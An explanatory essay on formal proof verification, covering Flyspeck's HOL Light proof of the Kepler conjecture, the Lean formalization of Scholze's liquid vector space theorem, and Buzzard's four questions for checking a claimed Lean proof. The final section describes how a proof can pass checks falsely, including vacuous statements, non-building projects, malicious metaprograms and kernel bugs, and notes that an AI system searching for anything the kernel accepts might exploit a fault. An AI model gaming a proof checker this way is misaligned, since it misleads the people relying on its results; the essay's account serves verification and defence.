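A few inequalities hold with equality at some point, so no method with a margin of error can prove them. In each case, that point is a corner of the box. The team calculated the value there exactly, used slopes to show that the function decreases away from the corner, and handled the rest of the box in the usual way.

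Hales and Ferguson also used interval arithmetic in 1998, but they relied on the processor's floating-point unit to round correctly. In their 2009 revision paper, Hales and colleagues count at least 400 places where the old code changes the direction of rounding, and each change affects every floating-point operation that follows. The HOL Light version proves the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem, which is far slower. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the formal version and described it in his thesis at Pittsburgh, made it feasible by having an ordinary program work out in advance how to divide each box and how many digits to keep. HOL Light then replays those decisions and checks the result, much as it checks a certificate for a linear program. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces to check them in parallel on Microsoft's cloud.

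### Copying the proof or rewriting it

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original text faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it. He calls himself a revisionist, and had been looking for a simpler proof since before Flyspeck began. In a 2002 lecture, *Sphere Packings in 3 Dimensions*, he conceded that the 1998 proof was not a "proof from the book", Paul Erdős's expression for a perfect proof. He also outlined a second-generation proof.

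Formalization gave Hales more reasons to revise the proof. Every concept in a formal proof needs its own library of lemmas, so a proof with fewer concepts is easier to formalize. The 1998 proof used many, partly because Hales and Ferguson had turned to the computer only after doing as much as they could by hand. It was also newly announced, whereas other large formalization projects had started from proofs that mathematicians had been polishing for years. Every week Hales asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing text would do more for the project, and until shortly before the end he concluded that revising would.

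For some years this went badly, as the text grew whenever he made it more precise. At one point it reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the growth came from fully defining the 1998 division of space into "decomposition stars", a complicated hybrid of two standard divisions.

In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different partition. He seemed at first to be claiming a new proof of the Kepler conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. His partition could still replace the decomposition stars. Its rules were simpler, though it required more cases and longer calculations. This suits a formal proof, because people have to write the text but a computer can handle the cases. Hales rebuilt the proof around Marchal's cells and published it in 2012 as *Dense Sphere Packings*, the book that served as Flyspeck's blueprint. The text of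 the final proof is about 300 pages long.

He also replaced planar graphs with hypermaps, which Georges Gonthier had used in his formal proof of the four-colour theorem. The hypermap of a planar graph has a marker, called a dart, in each corner of each face, and three rearrangements of the darts, which correspond to going around a face, going around a node and crossing an edge. Arguments about how curves divide a surface then become arguments about finite lists, which suit a proof assistant much better.

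Hales also moved the code to another programming language and spent months reworking the inequalities until a run without formal verification took about ten hours. He says the collection of inequalities the team formally verified is "completely different" from the 1998 one, although the algorithms changed little.

Flyspeck therefore established that the Kepler conjecture is true but did not certify the manuscript that the twelve referees had read. A mailing-list message signed Mark, sent five weeks after the project was completed, nonetheless described the result as a formal proof of "Hales' 1998 Kepler Conjecture proof". The official account does not claim that the project verified the original text or code.

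The one partial exception is the classification of tame graphs. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized it early, when it still used the 1998 definition of tameness, so they could test the original list. Its 5,128 graphs included every tame graph, along with duplicates and some graphs that were not tame, and a list of 2,771 would have been enough. Hales later changed the definition to fit the new proof, which is why the final list is so much longer. For the rest of the manuscript, the best evidence is the errors the team found while rewriting it.

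### Errors in the 1998 proof

The most serious problem was the gap concerning simple polygons in the main estimate, which the official account describes as the most technically challenging part of the text. The estimate concerns the regions into which a graph divides the sphere around the central ball. Hales wanted to assume that each region's boundary was a simple polygon, a single loop that does not touch itself, but some regions might have an island in the middle. He dealt with these by sliding the island around the sphere, which leaves the relevant quantities unchanged, until it was close enough to something else for a new edge to connect them.

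He had overlooked that the island might get stuck. One of its balls could bump into a ball on the far side of an existing edge. The sliding would then have to stop, and the existing edge would block a new one.

The 2009 paper takes about 13 pages to show that this cannot happen. It supposes that two centres, v and w, are as close as they can be, exactly 2 apart, with at least one edge passing between them. It then derives a contradiction from each possible arrangement of such edges. In one arrangement, an angle would have to be less than 1.3 radians even though it is the sum of three angles greater than 0.5, 0.8 and 0 respectively.

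*Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, calls the oversight a real gap that would probably have gone unnoticed without Flyspeck. That seems right, since the referees had already spent so long on the paper. But the team noticed the gap while preparing the blueprint, because they were writing out the argument in enough detail to formalize it, not because a proof assistant's kernel rejected a step.

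The same paper lists errata in the 2006 publication. Many are misprints that any reader would correct without thinking. Others could have stopped a reader, or misled one:

- A constant appears as 0.2274 when it should be 0.02274.
- The definition of a quantity called δ_loop, with its two values, is missing. It was in an earlier preprint and dropped out before publication.
- Two definitions of the same term disagree about whether it allows a certain kind of configuration.
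- The proof of one lemma cites a theorem for a bound on each half of a cluster, which the theorem does not directly provide. The repair needs a new argument and several more computer calculations.

Bauer and Nipkow's work also uncovered a bug in the original Java program that listed the tame graphs. The bug was in a shortcut for symmetrical cases that the 1998 run never used, so the original list was right. But the same bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs, and an omission like that could hide a counterexample.

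Hales and colleagues write that formalization corrected "hundreds of small errors". The team was writing a largely new text and presumably made new mistakes along the way, so this can't be taken as a count of mistakes in the 1998 manuscript. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) observes that mathematicians tolerate small errors well, but that these errors are a constant source of confusion and frustration.

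None of these errors threatened the theorem, which fits what the referees had concluded about the approach. The nonlinear inequalities are probably the least examined part of the original proof. From 2004 Sean McLaughlin rewrote most of the code more cleanly, which gave the team more confidence in the old calculations. But the 2009 paper reports that some calculations the proof relied on were hard to find in the original source code, and it gives the number of one that a search of the project's website did not find.

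### Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi

In 2009 the team estimated that Flyspeck was about half finished. The formalization of the written text had barely started, but three doctoral students had written theses on the three computer parts. Much of their work is not in the final proof. Steven Obua had used linear programming in Isabelle to eliminate all but 206 of the 2,771 tame graphs, and Roland Zumkeller had worked on the nonlinear inequalities in a third proof assistant, Coq. Solovyev later completed both parts in HOL Light by other methods, and only the classification of tame graphs stayed in Isabelle.

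That work had begun in 2008 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and a conference in Hanoi the next year turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration. Hales directed the project from Pittsburgh, where Solovyev was chief programmer. Nipkow's group in Munich handled the tame graphs. Hoang Le Truong led the group in Hanoi, and the completion announcement credits him as chief formalizer, with eight others under him on the text. John Harrison, the author of HOL Light, supplied most of its libraries for geometry and analysis. He also wrote a tool for arguments made "without loss of generality", in which mathematicians choose convenient coordinates and trust the reader to see that the choice doesn't matter.

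Hales wrote the new proof so that people this far apart could work on separate pieces of it. He kept the chapters as independent as he could and broke long proofs into short lemmas.

Contributors could write in their own styles. The Hanoi group wrote its own tactics and gave some of them Vietnamese names, such as `nhanh`, which means "fast". Hales had his own shortcuts for producing long scripts with few keystrokes. This freedom sometimes caused trouble. The project ended up with three subtly different list libraries and two definitions of planarity. The Isabelle part defined a planar graph as anything that a certain drawing procedure could produce, while the HOL Light part used Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of nodes, edges and faces. Somebody had to prove how the two definitions were related before the two parts could be combined.

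The team explained that connection in an unpublished 84-page appendix, which also gives details missing from *Dense Sphere Packings*. The book skips the proof of one key inequality, describing it as a delicate computer calculation, and the appendix shows how to break that inequality into hundreds of smaller ones. Anyone repeating the formalization from the book alone would still have had a lot to work out.

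The book and the formal proof changed together for years, so lemma numbers were useless as references. The team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that stayed with it through every revision. OUIJTWY, for example, is the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees, written with inverse trigonometric functions. The code appears in both the book's source file and the HOL Light script, so a reader can search for it to go from one to the other. The source file also labels each definition with the name of its formal counterpart.

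These codes showed people where to look, but they could not guarantee that the two versions had the same meaning. Whenever someone changed one version, someone had to change the other, which Hales says took considerable effort.

### What Hales would do differently

Most of Hales's regrets concern the tame graphs, which were Flyspeck's first big success. Around 1993 he wrote a program to generate planar graphs, with no thought of verifying it. Bauer and Nipkow took that procedure as their definition of a planar graph, which was convenient then. Years later Hales had to prove in HOL Light that the procedure was correct. By then the code was a translation of an Isabelle translation of an ML translation of his old Java program. The program stored the same information about each graph several times, so he also needed a series of lemmas to show that the copies always agreed. He calls it "a very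 unpleasant experience", and concludes that one should never verify code that was not written for verification. Other programs for generating planar graphs were available, and he thinks this part of the project badly needs redoing.

For a second formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, he would also stop maintaining separate text and formal versions. He would want to write the text in a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English from which software can generate the formal version. The tracking codes would then be unnecessary.

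The libraries were another compromise. Apart from those by Harrison, they contain mostly lemmas that are only as general as the proof of the Kepler conjecture required. For instance, the Flyspeck team used a special case of the Jordan curve theorem, which concerns how a closed curve divides the plane, and avoided matrices altogether. This probably saved time, but it left less for other projects to reuse, and Hales would like the material reorganized.

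He is least satisfied with the nonlinear inequalities. The team had enormous freedom in choosing them, and he says the collection they chose is "in no sense" optimal. Most of the running time goes on small boxes where a function comes very close to zero, and he thinks it would help to centre the Taylor approximation on the point where the function is largest, rather than on the middle of the box, as the team did. In 1998 he and Ferguson calculated bounds on second derivatives once and reused them. The formal version recalculates them every time it divides a box, a change he says the team made "for no good reason". He suggests that machine learning might find a set of inequalities that takes less computation to verify, and he would like to see the whole verification run on a single laptop.

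## Formalizing Scholze's theorem on liquid vector spaces

The theorem in Scholze's challenge is that, for real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V, the groups Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) are zero for every i ≥ 1.

### Measures, liquid spaces and Ext groups

A profinite set is a limit of finite sets. The infinite decimal expansions form one, since the first digit sorts them into 10 classes, the first two digits into 100, and so on. Scholze points out that people learn in school to build the interval from 0 to 1 out of this set, by treating pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… as the same number. A condensed set records, for every profinite set, the maps from it to the space being studied.

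This makes algebra easier. For example, the real numbers can be given the discrete topology, in which no two numbers count as close. The map that sends each of these numbers to itself in the ordinary real numbers is continuous and matches the two sets one to one, but the two are different topological groups. The kernel and cokernel, the usual algebraic tests for a difference, are both zero. Among condensed groups, the cokernel is not zero, so it can be used to tell the two groups apart.

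On a finite set, a p′-measure assigns a real number x to each point, and its size is the sum of the values |x|^p′. For a general profinite set, one takes a limit of such measures while keeping their sizes bounded. A p-Banach space is a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by a real number a multiplies its size by |a|^p. If p = 1, this is an ordinary Banach space. If p is smaller, the vectors of size at most 1 need not form a convex set. For example, if p = ½ and the size of (x, y) is |x|^½ + |y|^½, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but their midpoint has size √½ + √½, or about 1.41.

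Clausen and Scholze call a space p-liquid if, for every p′ < p, each map from a profinite set S into it extends in exactly one way to the measures M_p′(S). The extended map sends a measure to an integral, so being liquid is a form of completeness. They first tried ordinary measures, with exponent 1. This failed because the algebra can combine two Banach spaces into a larger space that is not locally convex, and the definition excluded such spaces. Exponents below 1 include them. The theorem needs two exponents because a combination of p-Banach spaces is only certain to be p′-Banach for every p′ < p.

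Ext groups describe such combinations. An extension of an abelian group A by an abelian group B is a group that contains B and becomes A when one collapses B to zero. The pairs (a, b), with a in A and b in B, always form an extension. Ext¹(A, B) records all the extensions, and it is zero if the group of pairs is the only one. If A and B both have two elements, the hours on a four-hour clock form a second extension, so Ext¹ has two elements. Ext², Ext³ and so on record longer chains of groups between B and A. The theorem therefore rules out any unexpected way of combining M_p′(S) with V.

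It follows that kernels, quotients and extensions of liquid spaces are also liquid, so the standard methods of algebra can be used in analysis. Clausen has sketched proofs of basic results about compact complex manifolds, using this theorem as a black box for all the functional analysis. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, write that the theory has already led to a new algebraic proof of Serre's GAGA, a classical result that connects algebraic geometry with complex analysis. Without the theorem, condensed mathematics would still work for the p-adic numbers used in number theory, but Clausen and Scholze would have lost their foundation for analysis over the real numbers.

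### Starting with the doubtful part

Commelin opened a discussion channel for the project on 8 December 2020, three days after the challenge, and invited Scholze to join, as the Lean community's *stream events* (2020) records. Scholze told him that the part of the proof he was unsure about was Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, the main technical ingredient, so Commelin made that the first target. Commelin, Buzzard and Topaz had a formal statement of Theorem 9.4 ready by 20 January 2021. They could not yet state the full theorem without placeholders, because Mathlib lacked much of the theory needed to define its Ext groups.

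One calculates Ext groups from a complex, a sequence of groups with a map d from each to the next, such that applying d twice always gives zero. The complex is exact if everything that d sends to zero came from the group before. Theorem 9.4 is a version of exactness with error bounds. Roughly, if d makes an element x small, then x must be close to something that came from the group before. For every ε > 0 there must be a y with

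‖x − dy‖ ≤ K‖dx‖ + ε.

The same constant K must work for every finite set S and every permitted V, because the next step passes from finite sets to profinite ones. The order in which one chooses the constants therefore matters a great deal.

The proof also replaces real numbers with Laurent series in T that have integer coefficients. Setting T = 1/10 turns such a series into a decimal expansion whose digits can be any integers, so 1 and 10T represent the same number. If we fix a bound on each coefficient, it can take only finitely many values, and the series form a profinite set. The real numbers lack this structure, which had made them awkward to handle in condensed mathematics.

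According to the project's code repository, the Lean community's *lean liquid*, the proof of Theorem 9.4 was announced on 28 May 2021, less than six months after the challenge.

### One lemma and the people who worked on it

The Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* let about 15 people work on a proof that hardly anyone understood. One part proves Theorem 9.4, and the other deduces the main theorem from it. Each part has a dependency graph showing which results rely on which.

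Lemma 9.8 of Scholze's notes shows how the work was divided. It concerns objects built from Laurent series, each of which has a size. The lemma states that for every positive integer N there is a constant d such that any object of size c splits into N parts, each of size at most c/N + d. The parts can't always be equal in size because the coefficients are integers, but the same d works however large c is.

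The blueprint breaks this into pieces small enough that one needs no advanced mathematics. If an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 has a finite total t, one can divide the numbers into N groups so that no group adds up to more than t/N + 1. Putting each number in turn into the group with the smallest sum so far achieves this. That group's sum is at most the average, which is at most t/N, and the new number adds at most 1.

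Someone can prove this in Lean without knowing what an Ext group is. The next lemma uses it to handle remainders. For example, splitting a coefficient of 17 into three parts gives 5 to each part and leaves 2 units over. The sorting rule then distributes the leftover units from all the coefficients. In the full lemma, each coefficient is a vector with several sizes, and the split has to be fair for all of them. Lemma 9.7 supplies a finite list of possible remainders, chosen so that quotient and remainder never have opposite signs in any relevant direction, and their sizes therefore add without cancelling. The proof of Lemma 9.7 uses Gordan's lemma, a standard result in convex geometry.

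The blueprint's printed version of the sorting lemma omits the condition that the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and is false without it. If the first number is 10 and the rest are 0, for example, one of two groups must get the 10, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 10/2 + 1. A reader could easily miss the omission. The formal proof can't pass without some such condition, which the numbers in the application satisfy. Lean doesn't check the blueprint's text, so people still have to proofread it.

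When the project became public on 20 January, several people offered to help but did not know where to start. Commelin suggested Lemma 9.7. Scholze told them that for Theorem 9.4 they needed only one of his lectures and its appendix, plus an appendix to the previous lecture. By 12 March the team had proved Lemma 9.8 in Lean assuming Lemma 9.7, which nobody had finished formalizing.

The definitions gave more trouble than the proofs. Lemma 9.8 depends on what Scholze called a polyhedral lattice, a grid of points with a suitable measure of size. In the discussion thread *polyhedral lattice* (Commelin, 2021), Commelin posted a first definition on 25 January, then called it "very wrong" two days later and replaced it with a `sorry`. He tried again in February, and Scholze noticed that the new version did not require the lattice to be finitely generated. A week later Commelin suggested the definition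 used in the blueprint, which is based on a finite set of elements that determine all the sizes.

On 12 March Scholze read the formal statement of Lemma 9.8, praised how readable it was, and asked where S came in. The constant d must not depend on S, but the code fixed S before choosing d. The code included a comment about this, but Lean does not check comments. Scholze wrote that if the constants in the theorem could depend on S, "the whole thing is completely vacuous", and he wondered whether the formal statement of Theorem 9.5, the version proved by induction, was wrong too. Commelin fixed the order about ten minutes later. The kernel would have accepted a proof of the weaker statement. The team caught the problem because Scholze, the theorem's author, was reading the code.

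The same conversation made the lemma more general. Scholze had required certain sizes to be rational numbers and thought Lemma 9.8 needed this. Commelin found that the formal proof never used the condition, and Scholze agreed to drop it.

### Working with unfinished definitions

In Lean, `sorry` can stand in for a definition as well as a proof. Commelin and Topaz describe how the team declared Ext with a `sorry` in place of its construction, then listed the properties it should have, such as that Ext⁰(A, B) is the group of maps from A to B. Other people could then use those properties immediately.

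They use the term "abstraction boundary" for this separation between how something behaves and how it is built. Mathematicians often rely on such boundaries, for example when they cite a theorem without reading its proof. On paper, if an author assumes a result and promises to prove it later, the reader has to check that the argument is not circular, whereas Lean checks this automatically.

The boundary was useful when the team changed their definition of Ext midway through the project, after finding that Ext needed to take whole complexes as well as single groups. Results that used only the listed properties still worked, and Lean flagged the ones that depended on the old construction. Other changes went less smoothly. In his 2022 talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin said that the team sometimes had to rework large proofs or libraries, and that "yes, it was painful".

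Commelin had tried to understand the written proof and says his attempts "all failed dramatically". He understood it better as he formalized it, because he could finish one lemma at a time and then stop thinking about its details. When someone asked in June 2021 who understood the proof apart from its authors, Scholze answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin."

### Corrections, and a reason for the detour

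In a question-and-answer post about the first six months of the formalization, Scholze reported that the proof in his notes was correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions", but that two of these were the kind of thing he had been worried about.

The first involved quotient norms and made him sweat "a little bit" one day. The quotient norm of a class of elements is the greatest lower bound of their sizes, which no element has to attain. A class might contain elements of size 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on, but none of size 1. An argument that picks an element of exactly the minimum size then fails, though one can usually pick a slightly larger element and keep track of the error. The ε in the formal version of Theorem 9.4 allows for this error. The blueprint's chapter *Some normed homological algebra* shows how to remove ε afterwards. If dx is not zero, choosing ε = δ‖dx‖ turns the bound into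 (K + δ)‖dx‖. The case dx = 0 needs a separate assumption.

The second problem was a hypothesis in Lemma 9.6, along with an imprecision near another result. The team corrected it quickly, but Scholze still took it seriously because the proof "walks a fine line". If one step had needed constants very different from those he had claimed, the whole argument might have collapsed. The two corrections show that his doubts about the details were reasonable, but not that the theorem was in danger.

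Scholze also learned why his proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he had only a technical reason for moving from the real numbers to Laurent series. When the team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry to prove Gordan's lemma, he realized that the move turned a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers.

In March 2021 he found an analogy with travel. If you drive everywhere, travel time is roughly proportional to distance, and the places you can reach in a given time form something like a disc. If you can also walk to a bus, take a train and fly, the time per kilometre falls on long trips, and the places you can reach form a highly non-convex region. The p′ rule is like the second case, since it gives a number x the size |x|^p′, and doubling x less than doubles its size. In a Laurent series, each power of T is like a separate means of transport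 that takes a fixed time per use. You find the total time by multiplying the number of uses of each one by its fixed time and adding the results, so the rule is simple and convex again.

After this, Scholze thought the detour had a clear conceptual reason. He had asked in the original challenge whether anyone could prove the theorem directly over the real numbers, and the formal proof does not answer that question. He posted the idea on a mathematics forum to see whether analysts already knew the method. When Terence Tao did not seem to recognize it, Scholze joked that a fatal mistake had become about ten times more likely.

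### Another year for the standard theory

After the first milestone, Scholze no longer doubted the main proof. He considered the experiment a success but said the challenge was unfinished. Deducing the full theorem from Theorem 9.4 took the team another year.

The mathematics in the second half was more familiar, but much of it was missing from Mathlib, so the team had to formalize results that a paper could cite in half a line. A status update they wrote between the two milestones lists this work. Morrison had contributed a definition of Ext. Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups form a category in which one can do homological algebra, the theory of complexes and Ext groups. Brasca and Topaz proved the snake lemma, which links exact sequences. In a Lean community (2021) discussion that September, Markus Himmel warned that proving the lemma in Lean would be "long and not particularly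 pretty", partly because the statement itself is so long.

The team also had to connect real-valued measures with the Laurent series in Theorem 9.4. Filippo Nuccio worked on the proof that M_p′(S) is a quotient of a space of measures whose values are Laurent series. This reduces the claim about Ext groups of M_p′(S) to one about the larger space. A second exact sequence removes a simpler part of that space and leaves the object in Theorem 9.4.

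In his notes, Scholze calculates Ext groups with Breen–Deligne resolutions, which replace each group by a chain of simpler ones. The proof that these resolutions exist uses results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin had already found a way to avoid the hard parts for Theorem 9.4, by listing the properties that the argument needed and finding an easier object that had them. For the full theorem, the team replaced these resolutions with a construction of MacLane's called Q′. It applies to all groups in a consistent way, and the result for two copies of a group is equivalent to two copies of the result for one.

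Q′ lacks another convenient property of Breen–Deligne resolutions, so the team needed an extra lemma: if all the groups Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) are zero, then so are all the groups Extⁱ(A, B). As far as they knew, this lemma had not appeared in the literature. In a later talk, Commelin listed the alternative to Breen–Deligne resolutions among the project's effects on the mathematics, along with an answer to a question in Scholze's notes.

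The team finished on 14 July 2022, during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) credits Commelin with leading the project, Topaz with "vast amounts" of the algebra, and 16 other people with helping to formalize the proof.

Scholze said afterwards that the first half had "radically changed" his confidence, because he could see the team following his manuscript line by line and catching small slips. He called the second half a really impressive achievement, but it did not raise his confidence, which was already at 100%. The campaign could have stopped in May 2021 if its only purpose had been to reassure him, but anyone less confident than he was in the remaining steps still had a reason to want the second half.

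### Showing outsiders what the definitions mean

The final theorem takes a few lines of Lean, but those lines depend on more than a thousand definitions according to Commelin's talks, and on several thousand according to his paper with Topaz. Custom notation also hides some of the details. After finishing, the team joked that they could have "accidentally" defined Ext to be zero, which would have made the theorem trivially true. They then asked how anyone could tell that they had not.

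Reading every definition was unrealistic, so they added a folder of examples with five short files, each about one of the main objects in the theorem. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains them to mathematicians with little experience of Lean. The files contain proved facts that a mathematician would expect to hold:

- The real numbers form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one, and any other field of this kind matches them in exactly one way.
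- Profinite sets have the three topological properties that characterize them, and any space with those properties gives a profinite set.
- The measures M_p′(S) agree with a separate definition of measures as functions that take a continuous function and return a number.
- Every p-Banach space has a measure of size that obeys the |a|^p rule, and a familiar space of infinite sequences is an example.
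- Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, where ℤ/n is the group of hours on an n-hour clock.

Commelin and Topaz compare this to the duck test, by which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. Some of the tests are stronger. The facts about the real numbers determine them completely, so no wrong definition could satisfy those facts. The calculation for ℤ/n rules out an Ext that is always zero but might not reveal a subtler mistake. The team therefore also proved that Ext has a universal property, which determines all the Ext groups once one knows the maps between objects.

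A sceptic still has to understand the words used in the tests, but that takes far less reading than checking the definitions. Scholze did not think checking all the definitions was feasible either. He said a person could more easily be convinced that a proof contained enough ideas to work than be certain that every definition in the statement was right.

### Easier conditions than Flyspeck's

The Liquid Tensor Experiment took 19 months, while Flyspeck took more than 11 years with a team of similar size. Lean may be part of the reason, but the conditions were also very different.

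Hales directed Flyspeck while rewriting his proof, but Scholze had a narrower role in the liquid tensor project, which Commelin and Topaz ran. He answered questions, often within minutes, and compared the formal statements with what he had meant. Because the team followed his text closely for Theorem 9.4, they could tell him whether that text was right. The Flyspeck team could not do this for the 1998 manuscript.

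The proof also needed no large computation. Much of the work in Flyspeck went into making its calculations feasible inside a proof assistant. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Lean mainly checked arguments that people had written.

Finally, the team could build on a library that many people were already improving. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a set of slides from 2022, counts 25 maintainers and describes a single revision that modified 117 files. Such changes could break code that relied on the library. In February 2021, Buzzard found that updating to a newer Mathlib had broken parts of the project. Some of the team's work remained useful after the experiment. Mathlib's *Exact sequences* describes its code as a reworking of a definition that the team had written for Scholze's theorem.

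## Checking a finished formal proof

The Liquid Tensor team wrote its example files for readers who trusted the team but wanted to know what the theorem meant. Someone who receives a formal proof from a stranger or an AI system has more to worry about, because the code may be too long for anyone to read, its author may not understand it, and it may contain a trick.

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody claims to have checked in Lean. They appeared on the blog of his Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarizes them. Nine days later the same questions formed the basis of the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics:

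1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

A person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Programs can do most of the other checking, but each check can fail in a different way.

### Is the statement right?

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½.

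Mathlib's definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, follows this closely. It states that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, except s = 1 and any s of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n.

A small change would make this definition vacuous. If n could be any complex number instead of a natural number, every s would have the form −2(n + 1), with n = −s/2 − 1, so the definition would exclude every s. A proof would then take only a few lines and would pass every mechanical check.

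A theorem's name doesn't show what has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a formal proof, warns that anyone can call a complicated-looking statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean's syntax is so flexible that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Beginners sometimes confuse stating a result with proving it, since Lean lets them define and name a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5.

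For example, a claimed proof with a theorem named `RH` came up in a Lean community discussion in September 2025. A reader found that the theorem was mathematically trivial and did not apply to the zeta function. It required a symmetry between s and 1 − s that the zeta function lacks, since the function's value is 0 at −2 but about 1.202 at 3.

A formal statement can also be sound but weaker than the announced result. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It presented this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description explicitly excludes that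 kind unless the author also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, Lean could not have caught the mismatch, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

The safest course is to use a statement that somebody else wrote before the proof existed. Mathlib contains several such statements for famous problems, and its maintainers have compared them with the originals. Under the guidelines, a Lean expert should confirm that the statement of any other theorem matches the claim.

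### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running Lean on all its files and checking whether it reports an error. The guidelines call for a complete project rather than a single file because Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and the project records which versions the author used.

A project can build without errors even if Lean has not checked the proof. In April 2025 someone asked the Lean community to look at a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and a reader pointed out that some of it used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language. The author rewrote it and reported that it now built. Eric Wieser replied that the project's configuration file was wrong, so the build command did nothing. A build can also succeed without checking the main theorem if no other file in the project imports the file that contains it.

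The editor's display is not a reliable check on a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) used a bug in Lean to put blue check marks beside a very short, worthless proof of the theorem.

Compiling also runs the author's code. Lean files can contain metaprograms, programs that construct parts of a proof, and a malicious one can interfere with Lean as it runs. A careful recipient therefore compiles the project in a sandbox, which keeps the code from reaching the rest of the computer.

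### Does the code prove that statement?

Even if the right statement is somewhere in the project, the final theorem may prove something else. A tool called comparator tests for this. The recipient first writes, or obtains from someone trustworthy, a short challenge file with the statement to be proved. According to Lean's manual, comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the submitted project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data.
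2. Outside the sandbox, it loads the data and replays the proof through Lean's kernel.
3. It compares the theorem that the proof establishes with the one in the challenge file.

The exported data contains no code to run, so a malicious metaprogram cannot affect the later steps. The recipient still has to trust the challenge file and the sandbox.

Challenge files also prevent arguments. In December 2025 Jason Rute told the Lean community that Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for each open problem in two existing collections. Anyone who received a supposed solution could then paste it into Lean's online editor and immediately show the author whether it failed to compile, changed the statement or assumed extra axioms.

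Flyspeck's team had to make one such comparison by eye. As Hales and colleagues explain, the theorem that HOL Light proved in a single session has this form:

(nonlinear inequalities) and (tame graph classification) ⟹ Kepler conjecture

Everything to the left of the arrow in the theorem is an assumption. The team proved the inequalities in HOL Light too, so nobody had to translate them. But the classification came from Isabelle, so the team translated it by hand and assumed it in HOL Light without a proof. Hales calls this the project's weakest link.

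A translation weaker than the Isabelle theorem would be safe, because the Isabelle proof would still establish it. A stronger one might be false. If the translator had left out one of the conditions that make a graph tame, for example, more graphs would count as tame, and the assumption that all of them are on the list might be false. HOL Light could still have derived the Kepler conjecture from that assumption, and each proof assistant would have accepted its own half of the work. Neither kernel can rule out such an error, but a reader can by comparing the two versions of the statement and all their definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

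Relying on the Isabelle part also requires trusting more than Isabelle's kernel. Isabelle can turn a definition into a program in the language ML, run that program outside the logic and accept the answer as a theorem. The project used this feature, so the result depends on the conversion and the ML system.

### Is the proof valid?

HOL Light's kernel has ten basic rules, three axioms and only a few hundred lines of code. Hales and colleagues report that experts think it extremely unlikely to produce a false theorem, except in unusual circumstances such as a user deliberately hacking it. The Flyspeck team had no reason to do that, but the risk is greater with AI-written proofs, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a fault without anyone planning an attack.

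At least three parties ran the whole Flyspeck verification: the team before the announcement, Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee. Each run included the nonlinear inequalities, which take about 5,000 processor hours to check. Repeating a run is a good way to catch a missing file, a computer fault or a mistake in recording what had finished. But it cannot catch a fault in the kernel or a mistranslated statement, because every run used the same kernel and translation.

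To guard against a fault in HOL Light's kernel, Mark Adams exported the main part of the proof to HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant, which also accepted it. This recheck covered the theorem that the inequalities and the postulate together imply the Kepler conjecture. It did not cover the proofs of the inequalities, and it could not show whether the postulate matched what Isabelle had proved.

*Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about an independent checker for Lean, compares three ways to guard against errors in a proof assistant: testing it, writing it again independently, and formally proving it correct. Testing is the weakest defence against soundness bugs, which let the assistant accept a false theorem, because these bugs are rare and tend to be in places the developers never thought to test. An independent checker helps because a second programmer will probably overlook different things.

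### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

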